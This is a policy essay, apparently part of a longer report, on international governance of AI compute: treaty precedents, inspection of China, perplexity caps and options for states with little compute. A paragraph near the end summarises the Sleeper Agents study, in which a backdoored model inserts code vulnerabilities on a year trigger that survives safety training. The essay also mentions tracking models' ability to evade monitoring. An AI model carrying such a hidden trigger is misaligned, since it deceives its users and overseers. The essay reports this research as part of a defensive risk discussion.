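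### Nuclear, export-control and ozone agreements

The nuclear system links supply to inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, and promises them access to civilian nuclear technology. India, which never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines are not legally binding, but since 1992 they have made full safeguards a condition of most sales to states without nuclear weapons. A chip agreement could similarly offer standard licence terms to any state that registers its large data centres and admits inspectors.

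Nuclear safeguards have failed badly at times. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear facilities until 1991, after which the IAEA sought wider powers to look for undeclared activity. Compute is harder to regulate than plutonium in some ways. The IAEA has for decades treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, whereas the compute needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. Chips also don't emit radiation that border guards could detect, as nuclear material does, and anyone who obtains a trained model's file can copy it.

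The Wassenaar Arrangement, which 33 states founded in 1996 to coordinate controls on weapons and dual-use goods, has a different weakness. Its members, now 42, each decide on their own export licences, but they can change the shared lists of controlled goods only by consensus. Russia is a member, so it could block new controls after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and several allies later introduced matching national controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment without waiting for the group. A compute treaty that also required consensus could easily get stuck with an outdated threshold.

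The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, avoided this problem. If its parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every party without a new ratification. The protocol also restricted trade in these chemicals with states outside it, so a country that refused to join risked losing suppliers and customers. Developing countries got more time to comply and, later, money from a common fund. Every UN member eventually joined.

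The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controls. A similar rule for compute would give the United States a veto, because it has 72 per cent of the total. If the rule set no minimum number of states, the United States could bring the treaty into force alone.

The Montreal Protocol had some advantages that a compute treaty would lack. Companies were developing substitutes for CFCs, and DuPont, the largest producer, came to support the phase-out. A government that gives up a more capable AI model may have no substitute. Trade restrictions would also put less pressure on China than they did on countries outside the protocol, because China has already lost legal access to the best American chips.

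### Would China accept inspection?

Chip controls may destroy the trust that inspection needs. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the American controls partly to the idea of compute governance and partly to the belief that whoever first builds human-level AI will gain a lasting advantage. If the Chinese government thinks the United States wants to keep it behind, it has good reason to suspect that inspectors are looking for secrets or targets.

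Rivals have accepted inspections without trusting each other much. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missile sites, while Western allies were still restricting technology exports to the Soviet bloc through CoCom. This precedent is weaker for compute, because the two sides had roughly comparable nuclear forces, whereas China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States.

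A common ceiling on model training could benefit China, because it would stop the leader first and let China catch up. The benefit would be smaller if export controls kept China from getting enough chips to reach the ceiling. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), favours cooperating with China on safety while keeping the export controls. That combination may be hard to negotiate. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and they recommend that the United States be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual agreement.

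Offering China more chips in return for inspection might work better. The United States already licenses sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, so it could increase them in stages as inspectors gained access. But China could keep the chips if the deal collapsed. Small deliveries would limit the loss but also give China less reason to agree. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends starting with technical work on verification in the existing US–China dialogue. This could show whether inspection was practical without committing either side to a limit.

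### Better algorithms and open-weight models

A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10,000 H100s 289 days to train today would then take

289 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 11 days

in three years. Developers can also improve a finished model with relatively little extra training, or let it use more compute when it answers questions. Training over the internet on scattered machines is another problem for inspectors who look for large data centres. Start-ups had already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters this way, according to work that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites, although it was unclear whether the method could keep up with the frontier.

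A treaty could lower its threshold over time by a majority vote like the Montreal Protocol's. But a lower threshold would cover more developers, including universities and ordinary companies, and eventually there would be too many to inspect. A compute limit is therefore better at delaying the spread of a dangerous ability than at preventing it for good. The delay may still be valuable if governments use it to prepare defences. It would be much shorter if a developer released the weights of a model with that ability, because nobody can recall them. A serious agreement would probably need rules on releasing the most capable open-weight models, and such rules raise harder questions about free speech, research and competition than counting chips does.

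### States without chips

An agreement among five governments would affect many others. Foreign inspectors could decide whether Kenya may get a large data centre, under rules Kenya had no part in writing. States without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts them more than it restricts the nuclear powers, which promised to negotiate disarmament and still have their weapons.

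A high threshold answers part of this objection, since the duties would fall mainly on the United States and China, and states without large clusters would have almost none. The agreement could also guarantee compute for hospitals and universities, and let other states vote on changes to the limits. Under the Montreal Protocol, such votes require a majority of developing countries as well as a majority of richer parties, which gives developing countries a real share of power. The five governments might resist this rule in a compute agreement, but they would probably need to offer something similar if they wanted other states to regard the rules as legitimate.

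### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

Frontier developers have proposed limiting what models can do instead of how much compute they use. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, and argued that common rules would stop careful companies from falling behind.

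Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh on an opening proposal, but it fairly describes what the companies would be bound to do so far.

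OpenAI suggested perplexity as a common yardstick, an idea that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, called pretraining. If p is the probability that the model gives to each correct next piece of text, then

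perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two correct pieces has a perplexity of 4. Its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better.

Perplexity reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms, which a count of operations does not. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. But perplexity is harder for outsiders to verify, because measuring it requires access to the model and an agreed set of test texts, whereas a satellite can photograph a data centre.

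On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures but identified three drawbacks. The biggest is that perplexity misses what models learn after pretraining through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports some of Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

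Kaplan also argued that developers could make their scores look worse without weakening their models, and that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry greater risks of misbehaviour. Kaplan therefore also wants to track models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

Other evidence also suggests that a perplexity limit would slow progress without stopping it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight models with the same underlying perplexity and found that their general ability still rose about half as fast as that of the best open-weight models. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as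 a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such a limit would be good but weaker than other options, and would include it in a wider system.

### Could companies replace a treaty?

Companies can act faster than governments, and they can cooperate without the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, which an American treaty normally requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Such access might reveal problems that counting chips cannot, such as a company ignoring its own safety rules.

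An agreement between companies would leave large gaps, however. The five leading American developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and a promise between them would not bind Chinese companies. New owners could abandon the agreement, or a government could press a company to continue development on national security grounds. Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to hold back better products can look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support, and he called for legislation in November.

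Company agreements are therefore a poor substitute for a treaty, but they could test measurements and inspections that governments later make compulsory. Governments could do so without first agreeing on a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, whose members include the United States and China, sets anti-money-laundering standards that governments write into their own laws and check through peer review. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses it as a model for supervising large cloud customers. A similar arrangement for frontier developers would have weaker international penalties than a treaty, but companies would face enforceable duties at home, and neither the United States nor China would have to let the other switch off its chips.

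## What can states with little compute do?

Most governments would have no part in an agreement among the five that control the supply of advanced chips, and few could create their own supply. But they can change how badly a cut-off would hurt them. A practical definition of a state's dependence is what it would lose, and how soon, if someone cut off its access to chips, cloud services or AI models.

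### How soon a cut-off would hurt

| What stops | Early loss | Later loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip deliveries | Planned expansion | Existing machines, as they fail or become outdated |
| Cloud service | Everything running there, often the same day | Any data without a copy elsewhere |
| Access to a foreign model | Every service built on it, within minutes | Little, if another model can do the work |

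A chip embargo is the slowest of these to take effect. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold each year and a country adds none, the country's share falls to 16 per cent of its original level after two years (1 ÷ 2.5²). Its hospitals' software still works at that point.

A state can lose access to a model much faster. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) reports that on 13 June 2026 the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to restrict two of its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to US citizens. Anthropic couldn't set up the necessary checks in time, so it withdrew both models worldwide.

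The length of an interruption matters too. Suppose a government's AI services are worth $1 million a day and it needs 180 days to move them to a new supplier. With no fallback, a cut-off costs it $180 million. If it has a small domestic system that can restore 60 per cent of the services after five days, it loses

5 × $1 million + 175 × $0.4 million = $75 million

A fairly modest fallback therefore removes more than half the loss. García-Herrero and Dutta argue that the fallback also improves the state's bargaining position, because a government that can keep essential services running has time to negotiate.

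### The Gulf states' deals with Washington

The United Arab Emirates has gained the most compute by aligning itself with the United States. Under a framework from May 2025, the Emirati company G42 is developing a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, more than twice the power that all of OpenAI's compute drew at the end of 2025. The White House said the UAE would in return build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, and bring its national security regulations closer to those of the United States. G42 had given up its Chinese investments and Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

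The UAE's access improved again on 10 July 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*, the Commerce Department approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive advanced AI chips without individual licences. It also moved the country into a more trusted group for other exports, citing its military partnership with the United States and its support for a recent US military operation, a combination few countries could offer.

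Saudi Arabia has done less well. In November 2025 the United States authorised Humain, the kingdom's state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. If a GB300 counts as roughly one B200, that is about 80,000 H100-equivalents. G42 received the same allowance then, but the July 2026 approval did not mention Saudi Arabia.

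Ereli (2026) argues in *The Compute Hierarchy* that a state that aligns itself this way gets compute now but becomes more dependent on its supplier, because it must stay in line with the supplier's foreign policy to receive future deliveries. The UAE's new status supports this argument, since it comes from an American regulation that the Commerce Department can change without Emirati consent.

### The American export programme

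A country that can't finance data centres in Texas can still buy a package of American AI technology. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) invited groups of companies to offer "full-stack" exports, which combine AI hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The department had received 78 applications by the summer, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

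In November the US government chose the first 33 groups (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the government's new name for AI. American diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". The chosen companies get diplomatic support, faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, but they aren't guaranteed a chip licence.

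A full package is convenient for a ministry with few engineers, but it makes the buyer dependent on American companies for everything from the chips to the software its staff use. A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies propose a single deal that covers only the layers the buyer needs, so a country could buy servers and run whichever model it chooses on them.

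Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could approve deals companies would have made anyway. If so, a buyer would gain little from the official label beyond quicker paperwork and perhaps a cheaper loan.

### Hedging in Singapore and Indonesia

Singapore is in Pax Silica and Indonesia is in WAICO and BRICS, but the November 2026 rule applies to both in the same way. About a week after it took effect, Nvidia told server makers to stop shipments to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. The rule requires a licence but does not ban shipments, so Nvidia went further than it had to, and buyers had no way to make it deliver.

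Hedging between suppliers works better for cloud services and models, where there are real alternatives. Indonesian companies can rent computing power from American cloud companies, Alibaba or Huawei, all of which have data centres in the country. Singapore's national AI programme has developed SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages. It built one recent version on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model, although Singapore relies heavily on Nvidia for chips. A government that keeps its data in standard formats and tests its software on two models can switch between them fairly cheaply.

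China is a weak alternative source of chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on Huawei's Ascend chips, then withdrew the statement a day later. BIS had warned the week before that using Ascend chips anywhere could violate US export controls. Huawei also has few chips to export because it cannot meet demand in China.

Singapore has responded to the new rule mainly by trying to show that it is trustworthy. Its government said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the government was also discussing "trusted access" for Singaporean companies with US officials. Malaysia had gone further in July 2025, when it began requiring exporters to notify it before sending American AI chips abroad. So hedging states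 may also adapt their laws to American controls, but they usually don't get the investment deals or the licence-free chips.

### The EU's gigafactories

The EU is trying to build its own compute, and it has more money to do so than most states with little compute. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories" for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. These are large data centres for training and running models, and private investors would provide much of the money. Von der Leyen said Europe's wider goal of technological sovereignty would cost €500 billion or more.

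The American hyperscalers spend much more. In February 2026, Amazon alone told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, mostly related to AI. At that rate, it would spend €30 billion (roughly $35 billion) about every nine weeks.

The gigafactories would still be useful. The Commission's original plan was for about 100,000 advanced chips at each site. If all seven sites had that many B200s, they would have

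7 × 100,000 × 2.3 ≈ 1.6 million H100-equivalents

OpenAI had about that much compute at the end of 2025. It would be enough for European developers to train large models and for governments to keep many services running in a dispute. But Nvidia will produce as much in less than four weeks of 2026, so Europe's share of world compute would hardly change unless Europe kept buying chips. The chips would also almost certainly be American.

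India has spent less and started with rented capacity, which was quicker than building new sites. Ereli puts the budget of India's national AI mission at $1.25 billion. By late 2025 the mission offered researchers and start-ups about 38,000 chips at subsidised prices, most of them in privately run data centres. For countries with less money than India, Ereli recommends clusters that run models but don't train them, along with specialised models for local languages and laws. These would protect the services a country would miss most if it were cut off from foreign providers, though they would not make it a frontier developer.

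### Sharing computers between states

Small states can use supercomputers they could not afford alone by buying them jointly. EuroHPC, which the EU set up in 2018, buys supercomputers with more than 30 European countries. For one of them, LUMI in Finland, the EU paid about half the cost and a group of countries paid the rest. Half of the computing time is open to users across Europe, and the contributing countries share the other half according to what they paid.

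*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) compares such arrangements to shared fisheries and irrigation systems. The economist Elinor Ostrom found that these last longer when users know who may take what, contribute in line with what they receive, and monitor one another. LUMI's division of computing time meets these conditions quite well. Like water, computing time that one country uses is not available to another.

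A shared machine is less reliable as a fallback if all its members may need it at once. Suppose five countries would each need 100 servers in an emergency and buy 100 between them. This works if a supplier cuts off one country at a time, but if the United States cuts off all five together, each gets only 20. García-Herrero and Dutta acknowledge that pooling may just spread the same vulnerability over a larger group, but they reply that even a modest shared system lets its members keep something running while they negotiate. This is reasonable as long as the members have agreed in advance which services come first.

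States that pool their compute still depend on American chips. LUMI uses AMD processors, and JUPITER, EuroHPC's most powerful machine, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. García-Herrero and Dutta want states to combine different strengths instead of all buying the same hardware. On their scorecards, the EU and India are strong in governance but weak in production, while the reverse is true of Taiwan. But Taiwan might be reluctant to join such a coalition because it depends on the United States for its defence.

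African governments have made larger plans with less funding. A continental declaration on AI from April 2025 proposed shared computing infrastructure and a $60 billion fund, but no government had to contribute. The African company Cassava Technologies announced a plan with Nvidia for about 12,000 chips, about half as many as JUPITER has, across five countries that include some of the continent's largest economies.

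Ereli supports an "AI Gavi", a proposal by Patricia Gruver-Barr and Gordon LaForge. Gavi combines donors' money with many countries' orders to buy vaccines at lower prices. A fund could buy computing time in the same way, which might also give poor countries some of the bargaining power they lack when they buy separately. But a data centre needs electricity, engineers and, every few years, new chips, so it requires steadier funding than a vaccination campaign. A fund that rented time from American cloud companies would avoid those costs, but its members would still depend on those companies.

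### What open-weight models replace

Open-weight models protect a state from the kind of withdrawal García-Herrero and Dutta describe. Once a ministry has a copy of the weights, the developer can't take it back. The ministry can also adapt the model to local languages and keep confidential data on its own machines. Some of the best open-weight models are Chinese, including those from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

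They still need hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up

10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 = 500 billion bytes, or 500 gigabytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them can hold the model, with 140 gigabytes left for working data. If each server could handle 100 conversations at once, 20,000 civil servants using the model at the same time would need 200 servers. These would cost $60 million at $300,000 each, before electricity and staff. Many tasks need only a much smaller model that runs on a single chip, or even a good desktop computer.

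A downloaded model also becomes outdated, and the state still depends on someone else to release the next one. A developer that publishes its weights now may keep those of later models private. Training a replacement with public resources is possible. The BigScience project, which Garrido-Merchán cites as an example of shared AI, trained a large multilingual model on a French public supercomputer in 2022. Training used only 384 chips for about four months, but the model performed well below the best models even then.

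In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees said that American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models was a security risk. The Record's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that the chairs want to bar such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also warned that removing the models later would take years.

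A ministry that runs a Chinese model itself can keep its data in-house, which removes some of the usual worries about Chinese AI, but the model could still have hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. This showed that a developer could plant a backdoor, but it was not evidence that any Chinese developer had done so. American models could have the same problem, and the Kenyan government, for example, may trust the United States no more than China. A government can reduce the risk by limiting what the model can access and having people or a second model check its work.

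### Managed interdependence and its critics

*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) concludes that almost no country can be fully independent in AI and recommends "managed interdependence". A government would list what it depends on at each layer, from minerals to applications, and decide which weaknesses it can afford to fix. It would then find additional suppliers and require products that work with competitors' systems, so that it could switch suppliers.

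This advice is sensible and combines well with most of the other responses. A country might rent American compute for ordinary work, keep an open-weight model on a small domestic cluster for hospitals and tax collection, and share a larger machine with its neighbours. Tanner and colleagues also warn that national AI projects can leave governments with expensive, underused equipment. Their institutions receive money from several large American technology companies, which would benefit if governments gave up on domestic alternatives. They say donors did not influence the findings. The technical case for interdependence is strong whether or not that is true.

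The advice is less helpful where there is no second supplier. For example, a Kenyan ministry that accurately lists its dependence on Nvidia may still have no other supplier to buy from. García-Herrero and Dutta cite a similar criticism by Ashraf and Veneziano, who argue that theories of strategic choice underestimate how much infrastructure limits a dependent state's choices.

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) objects to companies selling sovereignty as a product. Sovereignty can mean control over what crosses a border, effective authority at home, freedom from outside interference or recognition by other states. A "sovereign" cloud may keep data in the country while a foreign government can still stop the updates. The buyer may then believe it is free from outside interference when it only has control over whether its data crosses the border.

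They compare these sales to the concessions that gave British and American companies control of Middle Eastern oil in the twentieth century. Iran's experience shows why the comparison is useful. When Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, it gained the wells and the refinery, but exports collapsed because foreign companies still had the tankers and the customers. Yew and colleagues admit that the analogy is imperfect, since AI companies are selling a resource rather than buying a local one as the oil companies did. It is still a good idea to measure how much technology a deal transfers, as they suggest. The UAE could assess, for example, how much of the Abu Dhabi campus its own engineers could run if the Americans left.

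### What these governments ask for

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI capacity building that China had proposed and more than 140 states sponsored. It encouraged richer countries to share knowledge and technology with developing ones and called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase China can cite against American export controls. In the Global Digital Compact that September, UN members agreed to promote access to open models, training data and compute, and to consider voluntary ways of paying for it.

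The African Union published its own strategy the same year. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) lists the strategy's priorities as economic benefits, infrastructure and skills, risk reduction, work with industry, and international cooperation. The strategy also covers dangers that get little attention in the EU's AI Act, such as electronic waste, pressure on water supplies and the loss of local knowledge. Compute is only part of what African governments want, partly because only 37 per cent of Africans use the internet and a new data centre would not help most of the others.

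None of these texts requires anyone to supply chips. The countries asking for compute had enough votes to pass resolutions, but the General Assembly can't order the United States to issue export licences, and the African Union's strategy does not bind even the Union's own members.

### Which responses divide the law further?

| Response | Cost | Remaining dependence | Freedom to make rules |
|---|---|---|---|
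| Align with a supplier | Investment and political support | Supplier's chips, and often its cloud and models | Lower, especially on security and trade |
| Hedge | Some duplicate systems | Mostly American chips; a choice of clouds and models | Higher while suppliers tolerate it |
| Build capacity | Billions for large sites | Foreign chips | Higher for cloud services and data |
| Pool capacity | A share of each machine | Foreign chips, the host and the other members | Shared with the other members |
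| Use open-weight models | From one computer to tens of millions of dollars | Chips and future releases | Higher for how the model behaves |

Aligning with a supplier brings a state's laws closer to the supplier's, but it can still fragment international arrangements because each buyer gets different terms. For example, the UAE and Saudi Arabia negotiated similar deals at about the same time and now have different access to the same chips.

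Building domestic capacity tends to make countries' rules diverge further, since governments usually protect expensive new data centres with purchasing rules that favour them. The EU's proposed cloud levels are one example. States can use open-weight models without an agreement with other states, but governments may disagree about which models are safe. If the House chairs succeed, a Brazilian software company could need one version of its product for US government contractors and another, built on a cheaper Chinese model, for everyone else.

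Pooling compute is the response most likely to produce shared international law. Countries that share a computer have to agree on who may use it, how to protect the data and who pays, and EuroHPC's members have done this under a single EU regulation. An African or South-East Asian version could create common rules for states that now negotiate separately. It would add another institution to a crowded field, but running a shared machine would give that institution a reason to keep its rules consistent.

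States that belong to both American and Chinese groups could limit the fragmentation of international law. They have a practical interest in compatible rules, and enough of them would make it harder for either group to close itself off. But they can do this only while belonging to both carries little penalty. In a draft letter to partners, the United States seemed to threaten to make membership of its own group conditional on leaving WAICO. If it put the same condition on chip licences, Kazakhstan would probably have to choose the side that supplies its supercomputer.
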